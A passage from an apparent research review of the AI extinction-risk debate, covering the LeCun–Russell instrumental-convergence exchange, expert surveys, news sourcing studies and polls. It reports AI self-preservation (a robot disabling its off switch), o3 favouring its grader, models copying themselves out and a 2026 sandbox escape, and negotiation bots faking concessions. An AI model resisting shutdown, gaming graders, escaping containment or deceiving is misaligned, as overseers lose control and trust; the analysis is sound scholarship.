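Ng accused large companies of promoting fear of extinction to burden their open-source competitors with regulation. A more careful version of this argument does not assume a deliberate scheme. De and colleagues (2026), who study how companies talk about safety, argue that safety becomes "a strategic discourse" controlled by those with the resources to influence public understanding and regulation. A company that warns of grave danger advertises the power of its product, presents itself as the responsible party, and gains a say when governments write the rules.

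People who believe in the danger usually reply that the fear is older than the companies. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* is a post by someone who has been close to the safety community since at least 2009, before any of today's prominent AI companies existed. Norbert Wiener gave his warning half a century before that. This history shows that company heads didn't invent the fear, though they may still profit from it now. Profiting from the fear wouldn't make it false. Companies that sell smoke alarms benefit from people's fear of fire, which is a real danger.

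The word "hype" implies both exaggeration and self-interest. The charge of exaggeration has become much harder to sustain, because AI systems have done many things that critics once dismissed as marketing. The charge of self-interest is easier to defend, because the company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which committed them to nothing, were not among the prominent signatories of the 2025 call for a ban. That is a reason to be wary of what the companies say, but it does not count against Hinton, who left his company before speaking out, or against arguments that anyone can check.

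### "Machines have no drive to seize power"

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article in *Scientific American* telling readers not to fear the Terminator. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce this drive "any more than horns do". LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and others debated it with him. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

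Russell replied with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. His example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell said the robot's best plan always includes pressing the button, even without hatred or a survival instinct.

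Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and *p* is the chance that the person switches the robot off before it gets there. The robot can expect a reward of 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it should press the button whenever *p* is above zero.

LeCun did not dispute the example, but he thought it could arise only if people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give it no safeguards. Nobody builds cars without brakes, he said. Zador added that attacking people would be risky, because they would retaliate. Both objections fit into the same calculation. If *c* is a penalty that designers attach to harming people, and *r* is the chance that retaliation stops the robot, then pressing the button is worth 1 − *r* − *c*. The robot should now press only if

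*p* > *r* + *c*.

LeCun wanted designers to make *c* large, Zador expected *r* to be large, and Russell had set both to zero to show what happens without them.

Each penalty covers only the behaviour that its designers thought of. Zador remarked that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field and would not need to kill anyone. Russell answered that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. A penalty for hurting people would not prevent that. The value of *r* also shrinks as a machine becomes more capable, so a weak robot may behave well for a reason that will not apply to a strong one.

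LeCun was more persuasive about correcting mistakes. He argued that societies can influence people only from outside, through education and law, while engineers can change a machine's objective directly. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because competent engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, since the engineers made the mistake and then fixed it, but it leaves open whether people could still fix such a mistake in a system able to resist.

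Bengio, trying to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to accept the remaining risk. Bengio himself did not expect such machines soon, and was more concerned that a greedy or foolish person would release a dangerous one. But he doubted one of LeCun's remedies, which was to train other AI systems to set the objectives, much as some neural networks learn by trying to satisfy a second network that judges their output. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed judge does not work. OpenAI's o3 is a good later example. Højmark and colleagues found that training had made it increasingly inclined to side with its grader.

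A later reader, in *Review of "Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador"*, did not think anyone had significantly changed their mind. Most of the debate was about whether a power-seeking plan could be the best one, when the more useful question is how often it would be. Zador came closest to asking this when he compared the murderous robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural choice.

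Events since then support LeCun on the narrow point and Russell on the larger one. Nobody has found a built-in wish to dominate in an AI system, but systems have deceived people and got round restrictions without one. Krueger notes that models in experiments have many times tried to copy themselves out of the computers they were running on. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and he says the company did not find out for days. None of this amounts to a permanent loss of control, but it makes it harder to believe that only incompetent designers would let such things happen.

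### Does ignorance explain the scepticism?

Even if the replies are as good as their supporters think, many researchers may remain unconvinced because they do not know the arguments. Severin Field tested this explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 report on 111 AI experts, most of them academics. About 10 per cent of the people he emailed took part. He asked participants how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements based on objections in 42 of Gates's transcripts.

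Field reports in his abstract that 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (his table has 77). But 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42 per cent that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth must have agreed with both of the first two statements, so agreeing that researchers should be concerned evidently did not require believing that the risks were as serious as often claimed.

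He also writes that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the rest knew a little. Respondents who were least familiar with such terms tended to be the least concerned. Among people who did not know much about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems that are hard to check, 41 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew the term well.

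Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But worry could equally explain familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety and to make it their job. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship in the subject, so they were bound to know its vocabulary.

Safety researchers could account for most of the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated. That correlation was −0.23, so one explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Safety researchers made up about 9 per cent of the sample, and their agreement that the risks were overstated was about 1.7 points lower than everyone else's on a five-point scale. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, familiarity scores had a standard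 deviation of 1.3, and familiarity made no difference to the other respondents' views, the correlation would still be about −0.19.

Field's survey included an experiment that addressed the question more directly. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, including Russell's summary of the alignment problem and, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. If ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's summary should have made respondents more concerned. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The experiment was small, with 87 people reaching the last part of the survey, and five minutes' reading is a weak treatment. Gates's hour-long conversations seem to have shifted opinions more, although without a comparison group nobody can tell how much.

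Gates's interviews also show that researchers can accept the alignment argument without knowing the literature. Of the 55 who thought it valid, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were more sympathetic, but Gates calls this effect weak. Whether researchers expected AI with broadly human abilities to arrive at all was a better predictor, and expecting it was close to a precondition for worry. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more sympathetic (a correlation of about 0.37), as were those with more highly cited work. Gates tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be flukes, but they do not support the suspicion that worried researchers do not understand machine learning.

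Other sceptics know the arguments thoroughly, including LeCun and Garfinkel, for whom more reading would not have settled the matter. LeCun told Russell in 2019, "It's not that I don't understand it." In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's own institute in Oxford, critically examined Bostrom's case and spent nearly 25 minutes on instrumental convergence alone.

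People can also know an argument for years before it worries them. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a 2026 post by someone who had read the safety forums for years and found a list of reasons to expect catastrophe intellectually convincing in 2022. But it "didn't feel that real", and the writer did little about it until the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

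## Analyses of news coverage: whom journalists quote

Most people learn what specialists think about AI from the experts journalists quote, and a small group of people supplies many of those quotes. Researchers who object to the coverage usually complain that the press is obsessed with killer robots, while academics who study the press more often complain that it repeats what companies tell it. Counts of articles and sources support the second complaint more than the first, although they leave a good deal unmeasured.

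### How a researcher gets into a story

For *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), Brennen, Schulz and colleagues interviewed 17 technology journalists in Britain about how they work. Lack of time explains much of their choice of sources. A reporter on a deadline needs a quick, clear and interesting remark, and an unfamiliar source may not provide one. One journalist said that reporters, particularly in broadcasting, find somebody with "a plausible manner" and then stick to them for perhaps too long. Some reporters at tabloids and online outlets also had traffic targets, which pushed them towards subjects that had drawn readers before.

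Press offices make journalists' work easier. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did it regularly. Some also admitted reusing quotations from other outlets, which a tabloid reporter described as bordering on stealing. A single remark can therefore appear in many stories by journalists who never spoke to the researcher, and readers who see it several times may think that several experts agree.

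Brennen and colleagues listed the 150 most cited academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States whose Google Scholar profiles named AI, machine learning or a related field, then dropped one British name for lack of reliable data. They searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for mentions of these people up to September 2019. The ten most mentioned academics received 77 per cent of all mentions in Britain and 70 per cent in the United States, while more than half the people on each list had none. The ten most cited academics received only 7.5 per cent of mentions in Britain and 3.6 per cent in the United States, so high standing among colleagues evidently does little to get a researcher into the news.

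A job at a company seems to do much more. Twenty of the British academics and 29 of the Americans also had paid company posts, and they received 57 and 72 per cent of the mentions. Brennen and colleagues estimated the effect with a model in which the expected number of mentions, μ, depends on five characteristics at once:

ln μ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₅*x*₅.

If *x*₁ is 1 for someone with a company post and 0 for everyone else, the post multiplies expected mentions by e to the power *b*₁, after accounting for citations, gender, length of career and academic field. The estimated multiple was 34.6 in Britain and 20.6 in the United States. Both estimates are very imprecise, as the published standard errors imply 95 per cent ranges of roughly 11 to 108 for Britain and 9 to 48 for the United States. Simple averages without any model give lower ratios, about 8 for Britain and 11 for the United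 States, but even a ratio of 8 is a large difference.

The cause is less clear. Companies have big press offices, but they also hire researchers who are already famous. The search counted mentions as well as quotations, so a story about a company's new product would add to the total of any listed academic who ran the company. It also covered only academics with British or American academic addresses, which would have left out Yoshua Bengio in Montreal.

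Researchers also decide whether to speak publicly. Kate Devlin of King's College London told Brennen and colleagues that she spoke to the public to "myth-bust", and David Hogg of Leeds University wanted people to understand the technology's limitations. By contrast, David Krueger told the Associated Press in 2023, in a story that PBS republished, that scientists hesitated to speak about extinction partly because they did not want to seem to suggest that AI was conscious or "doing something magic". The specialists most willing to give interviews before 2023 may therefore have been more sceptical than their colleagues, though three people's remarks are weak evidence for this.

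Reporters who quote an alarmed expert often look for a calm one too. Fox News described an essay in which the columnist Stephen Witt wrote that Bengio had trouble sleeping because he feared an AI would design a lethal pathogen, while Meta's AI chief looked forward to a new era of prosperity. The Fox writer guessed that readers would remember Bengio, "the guy who can't sleep".

Quoting one alarmed scientist and one unworried one has a bad reputation from climate reporting, where it made a small minority of dissenting scientists look like half the field. AI researchers have no comparable consensus, so the pairing is less misleading about whether they disagree. But it leaves out people with mixed views. Many respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey were hopeful about AI and still saw some chance of disaster. Neither Yoshua Bengio nor Yann LeCun represents that combination of views, which is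 also harder to fit into a headline.

Asking a few more experts still does not show how opinion is divided across the field. For *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, The Conversation asked five experts, and three said no. Even if the five had been a random sample of the field, that result would be compatible with anything from about 15 to 95 per cent of researchers saying no. The answers are also hard to interpret, because a researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe could reasonably say yes or no.

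### The chatbots that Facebook "shut down"

The best-known story that changed as outlets retold it began with *Deal or No Deal?*, a research paper that Mike Lewis, Dhruv Batra and three colleagues published in June 2017. They wanted to teach chatbots to bargain. Two programs had to divide a handful of books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each program had its own point value for each kind of object and no access to the other's values, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The programs first learned to imitate several thousand negotiations between people, then practised with reinforcement learning, which adjusted them to win more points.

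The points depended only on who got what, not on good English, so when the researchers let both programs adapt at the same time, the messages drifted into repetitive strings of words that people could not follow. Because the researchers wanted chatbots that could bargain with people, they stopped one program from changing, which kept its writing more or less like a person's, and trained the other against it. The paper mentions this in passing, as a detail of the method.

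By the end of July, news sites in several countries were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language, and some implied that the engineers had panicked. Batra called this coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a Facebook post. He explained that researchers had for decades studied agents that develop their own ways of communicating, and that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI.

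The headline was partly true, since the messages had stopped being normal English and the researchers had abandoned that version of the training. But the stories wrongly attributed the decision to fear. They also overlooked a result more relevant to safety. Some of the trained programs pretended to want an object that was worthless to them so they could later concede it. Nobody had programmed them to do this. They learned it because deception earned points, just as their English had degraded because bad grammar lost none. The fake concessions show more clearly than the invented language why some researchers worry about badly chosen scores.

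Researchers often have stories like this in mind when they criticise the press. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, discusses their complaints in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, an overview of the research. He writes that Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University called the coverage "sensationalised crap", and that many computer scientists at companies complain privately that it is relentlessly negative. Lipton had good examples, but most studies of large numbers of articles have not found relentless negativity.

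### Thirty years of one newspaper

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covered the longest period. Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI panel in 2009, and Ethan Fast collected more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published from January 1986 to the spring of 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic and ticked any of 15 hopes and concerns that it expressed, such as better health care or loss of control.

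Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But loss of control became a more common subject, and its share of AI articles more than tripled between the 1980s and the most recent years. Total AI coverage began to climb steeply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz noted that this followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about Horvitz's own panel, but said the cause was unclear. They also used that story as an example of fear of losing control. The story was considerably more alarming than the panel's report, so some of the rising concern they measured came from how the newspaper wrote about researchers, as well as from what researchers said.

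The figures for loss of control are based on only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if even one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule for military uses of AI, about four in five of the ticked paragraphs expressed the concern. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. They did not make the same check for loss of control in the newspaper. The check also covered only paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked, so it could not find any that all three had overlooked. However, a steady error rate would not create a rising trend. They also trained a program on the workers' labels, applied it to Reddit posts and found a similar rise between 2010 and 2015, which makes the trend more believable.

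### Counting the sources

Fast and Horvitz analysed what articles said about AI but did not count who said it. Three other studies did, covering different countries and years.

The first analysis, *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), examined eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' new products, announcements and initiatives, and about a third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), stated that a third of *articles* were based on industry sources, but Brennen and his co-authors later described the figure as a share of the individual sources. The two measures differ because one article can have many sources.

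In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. After training and a test of how well their answers agreed, three graduate students answered 40 questions about each article. The third study, Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), examined everyone *The New York Times* quoted or mentioned in a sample of articles from the first three months of 2024. The fuller version, *Selective Perspectives*, gives a separate figure for people from civil society, meaning charities, campaign groups and similar organisations.

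| Study | What the researchers counted | Companies | Academics or other independent experts | Campaigners or civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, Britain, 2018 | Share of all sources | 33% | 17% | No figure here |
| Vicsek and colleagues, US, 2021–22 | Share of articles with at least one such source | 75% | 64% | 4% |
| Barakat, US, early 2024 | Share of people quoted | 67% | At most 27%, including government | 6% |

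The rows cannot show a trend because each study counted something different. For example, an article that quotes five executives and one professor adds one to each column in the second row, but in the third row it counts as five executives and one professor. People from companies ranked first in every study, and activists were rare in the studies that counted them.

Articles that cited company sources also tended to be more favourable. Vicsek and colleagues separated sources with a stake in the product under discussion, including university researchers who were developing it, from all others. Articles focused mainly on benefits 71 per cent of the time when they cited only sources with a stake, 46 per cent when they cited both kinds, and 12 per cent when they cited nobody with a stake. This does not show that the sources made the articles favourable, because the subject of a story can affect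 both its tone and whom the reporter calls. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, while one covering a wrongful arrest may start with a lawyer.

Even when articles cited only people with a stake, about a fifth were mainly critical because the reporters added their own criticism. The share was 38 per cent at *The New York Times* and 7 per cent at the business-minded *Wall Street Journal*.

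Barakat also noticed that *The New York Times* called some company employees "AI experts" but introduced a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", although a professor may know as much about how such systems work. Her figure for company sources needs careful interpretation because her sample included business stories, such as one about the dismissal of a lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's company X. Many of the company sources were probably quoted because the story was about them, not because a journalist had asked them to judge a technology.

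Vicsek and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the complaint that the press dwells on killer robots, at least for these three newspapers before ChatGPT. Ninety per cent of the articles concentrated on the present. More than half mentioned shortcomings in AI's abilities, and only a few mentioned an existential threat to humanity. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, usually in criticism of hype.

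### After ChatGPT

Coverage then increased greatly. JRC (2025), a report by the European Commission's research service, counted 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream media between January 2022 and July 2025. Coverage peaked in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and surged again in May 2023 and early 2024. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public that May, and the statement on extinction came out at the end of the month, but companies were also releasing products rapidly, and a count of articles cannot show how much each of these contributed.

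Researchers disagree about the tone of the coverage. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a Columbia University study that found extreme utopian and dystopian portrayals in early coverage of ChatGPT, and argues that the dystopian ones far outweighed the utopian ones. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies, mostly of earlier coverage, which found that the coverage was largely positive and focused on economics. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023, which found their coverage more critical and nuanced than the usual picture of journalists hyping AI suggests.

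Some of this disagreement arises because researchers looked at different kinds of coverage. AI coverage includes both a tabloid headline from the week of the extinction statement and a business article about office software. Studies of headlines alone will also find more drama than studies of full articles. The vast majority of studies cover only American or British news, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024).

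In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) analysed 31 widely reported texts by prominent technology commentators, rather than the news stories about them. Most of the texts came from the year after ChatGPT's release. They classed 13 as enthusiastic about AI, 10 as "catastrophist", 5 as critical of both camps and 3 as presenting several views. They chose the texts to represent these positions, so the numbers do not show how common each one was. They also found that enthusiasts and catastrophists often wrote in similar ways. Both compared machines with people and tended to describe AI as an actor in its own right, which drew attention away from the people who build it.

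None of these studies sorted the people journalists quoted by whether they feared a catastrophe, which would be the most direct way to test whether the press quotes alarmed researchers more often than their numbers justify. Without that test, claims that newspapers have exaggerated or downplayed researchers' fears rest mostly on impressions from memorable headlines.

### Galanos and the "expanding experts"

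In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), the sociologist Vassilis Galanos followed a series of public warnings about AI between 2014 and 2018 and asked what qualified the people who gave them. Many were what he called "expanding experts", people eminent in one field whom others treated as authorities on a second, such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Galanos traced their statements from the press into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that experts in AI itself were largely absent from the debate. He recommended that governments involve AI experts.

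Counts of coverage give him some support. Musk's name appeared in 12 per cent of the British articles that Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined in 2018. Nerlich looked through roughly 200 British newspaper articles from 2007 to 2023 that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". In these articles, the astronomer Martin Rees was prominent from 2012, when he helped to found a Cambridge centre to study such risks. Some tabloids nicknamed it the centre for Terminator studies. Nick Bostrom appeared throughout, and Musk appeared from 2015. Hinton became a leading figure only in 2023.

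However, her search would tend to find people who use the phrase "existential risk". The phrase is in the name of the centre Rees co-founded, and Bostrom is known for his work on the subject. An engineer who told a newspaper the idea was nonsense might never have used the phrase, and so would not turn up in the search.

AI specialists also spoke publicly more than Galanos suggests. Stuart Russell co-signed Hawking's article in 2014, and Andrew Ng, LeCun, Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni all answered the warnings in the press. Most of them, though, were responding to a subject somebody else had raised. Galanos's point is more convincing as a claim about who set the agenda than about who spoke. It is also easier to show that officials quoted Musk than that his warning changed their policies.

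Galanos's argument became much weaker in 2023, because Hinton and Bengio clearly understood neural networks, and governments that listened to them were doing roughly what he had recommended. His study ended in 2018, so these later events do not show that it was wrong about its own period.

The idea of expanding expertise remains useful if people apply it evenly. Hinton knows how neural networks learn, which helps him judge how capable they may become. That knowledge gives him no special insight into whether governments would react in time, or how to estimate the chance of extinction. LeCun is also outside his field when he explains why people seek to dominate each other. Whether AI could destroy humanity depends on computer science, politics, economics and the study of risk, so anyone who answers the question is partly outside their own field.

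### Ten reactions to the extinction statement

The Science Media Centre is a British press office that collects scientists' comments on stories in the news and sends them to journalists, who may use them freely. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, the press office gathered responses from ten people in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Seven held academic posts in AI or computing. The others were a director of innovation at an AI institute, an ethics researcher and a philosopher.

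Two of the ten rejected the danger outright. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield said there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute called the idea unrealistic and thought it distracted people from the decisions of big technology companies. The philosopher Carissa Véliz also feared a distraction, and considered serious harm to democracy much more likely than extinction.

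At the other extreme, Martyn Thomas of Gresham College argued that it is prudent to treat superintelligent machines as a threat unless someone can prove that they could not eliminate humanity. Asked what could prevent that, he answered "Nothing." He still advised people to watch for companies seeking rules that would hurt their competitors.

Three people partly supported the statement. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London agreed that people should discuss and reduce the risk of extinction, but put misuse, lost jobs and concentrated power first. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey thought the threat could be real, but was more afraid of economic shock and false information than of anything like the Terminator. Tony Cohn of Leeds University expected machines with general intelligence eventually, though not soon, and said the time to start planning for much more powerful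 systems was "certainly now".

Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath complained that the statement gave no explanation of how AI could kill eight billion people, and thought it needed one. The last two, Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford and Oscar Mendez Maldonado of Surrey, emphasised misuse. Mendez Maldonado said that the document was more nuanced than the headlines and was mainly about what people do to each other with AI. That is hard to reconcile with a 22-word statement that mentions extinction but not misuse. He seems to have been thinking of the longer list of risks on the organisation's website. A reporter who copied his comment without checking would have misinformed readers about what Hinton and Bengio had signed.

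By one count, two of the ten dismissed the danger, four thought it deserved some attention, and four were mainly concerned about something else. A reporter could truthfully have written that experts were sceptical, that experts were divided, or that an expert feared there was nothing anyone could do. Ten comments also cannot represent the field. The press office did not list whom it had approached or who had declined, and those who replied had decided they had something to say about the statement. The list of signatories had the opposite bias, because people who disagreed with the statement had no reason to sign it.

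Cohn's comment also shows how the same names recur. AFP had also quoted him in December 2014, when he did not expect full AI in his lifetime. By 2023 he still thought it was some way off, but he wanted governments to plan for it. Few readers would have seen both remarks and noticed that a specialist whom journalists consulted for reassurance had become somewhat more concerned.

Other press offices also had material ready. The Center for AI Safety headlined its release "Top AI Scientists Warn" and named Hinton and Bengio first. RMIT, an Australian university, published *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, in which Matthew Warren, who directs a cybersecurity centre there, recalled the warnings of Hawking and Musk and called the new one hype. A journalist could have written a balanced story from these two documents without interviewing anyone.

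News organisations described the same signatories differently. In *The New York Times*, Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, described them as industry leaders warning about the technology they were building. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* called them executives. KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* called them experts, and Nerlich found that *The Guardian* also reported a warning from technology experts. Each label was accurate for some of the signatories, who included company heads, professors and the climate writer Bill McKibben. But attributing the warning to executives invites readers to wonder what the companies want, while attributing it to scientists makes it sound like a finding.

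News coverage did include some of the sceptics' points. DW noted that the statement did not specify the risks, how severe they were or who should deal with them, which was close to Cristianini's objection. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* gave prominence to critics concerned about exploited workers, stolen data and the resources AI consumes. Hardly any headline could have conveyed the most common view among the ten, that extinction might be possible but other dangers were more urgent.

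### What reporters can reasonably do

Journalists can fairly defend much of this. It is news when a scientist of Hinton's standing leaves a company to warn about its technology, whether or not most of his colleagues agree. Researchers really do disagree, so reporters who quote both sides are not inventing a controversy. Reporters also have good reasons to call companies, which build the leading systems and employ many of the people who understand them. One journalist complained to Brennen and colleagues that DeepMind had hired "every academic in the field". That was an exaggeration, but independent specialists are hard to find.

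Brennen and colleagues recommended that journalists seek out a wider range of academics, especially independent ones, and examine companies' claims more critically. At least one British outlet had started to record the gender of its sources, because reporters tend to go back to the same people. An outlet could also track its sources' company ties and publish the interests that experts declare. The Science Media Centre asked all ten of its commentators for their interests, and eight replied. Schroeder de Witt, for instance, had called for AI safety and cybersecurity researchers to work together, and disclosed that he was building an alliance for that purpose.

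Quoting a wider range of sources would help most with questions about what a system can do, since many researchers who never appear in the news could answer them well. It would help less with questions about extinction. Judging by the AI Impacts survey, a reporter who phoned researchers at random would mostly reach people with no particular interest in the subject. Researchers who have studied it closely are easier to find, but many of them chose the work because they were already worried about extinction.

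## Experiments and polls: what the coverage does to the public

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that a senior safety researcher at a leading company put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Ten days after the resignation, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) read a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believed AI leaders' claims about their technology destroying humanity.

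A poll can show that people are worried, but not whether the worry came from the news, from films, from using chatbots or from fear for their jobs. Experiments are a better way to test the effect of news coverage.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

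Hoes and Gilardi split participants at random into four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a possible catastrophe. Another read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in the same tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter.

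The headlines about catastrophe modestly raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, or 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's range. In June the researchers also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was about half as large in proportion and was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would be expected to look significant by chance even if none were true.

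If the headlines distracted people from AI's immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In February, the rating of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. The only result that looks like distraction came in May, when readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. In the larger June experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, and the published figures imply a 95 per cent range of about −0.2 to 0.4. A drop as large as May's is therefore unlikely to be real, and any such distraction must be small.

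The experiments are much less informative about the coverage people normally see. Participants read five headlines once and gave their ratings in the same sitting, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day or would grow over years. The control group had also lived through the news of 2023, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably seen many already.

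Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could be worried about all of them at once, whereas a regulator with a fixed budget has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Many of the critics were talking about institutions, so the result doesn't refute that part of their argument.

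### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but not the source of the warning. No experiment seems to have attributed the same warning to a professor, a company head and a celebrity and compared the results, or to have shown randomly chosen readers two experts who disagree about extinction. The 2023 Munk Debate came closest to the second design, but it had no comparison group. The gap is surprising because so much of the dispute is about whether to believe Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton or Sam Altman.

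Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This is indirect evidence against Landymore's view that the public believed what those leaders said, though people can distrust someone and still believe a particular statement. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that nearly six in ten Britons agreed with a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Without a version of the question that credited the prediction to someone else, it is impossible to tell whether his name made any difference.

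Scientists may not be ideal messengers either. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that Americans had a lower opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI science was causing unintended consequences. A researcher who warns about AI may confirm that belief and be thought honest for it, or may simply be blamed, and only an experiment could show which.

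Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see what the warnings have to do with them. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more than messages about extinction do. Campaigners also want people to act, however, and a message can raise concern without leading to action.

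### What the public and the experts believe

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 experts for the Pew Research Center. They surveyed the public in August 2024 and the experts between August and October. The public sample came from a panel recruited at random from home addresses and was weighted to match the population.

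The experts lived in the United States, had written or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, and confirmed that their work involved AI. Some of the conferences were about business, policy or ethics, so the group is broader than machine-learning researchers.

| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
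| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | About 60% |

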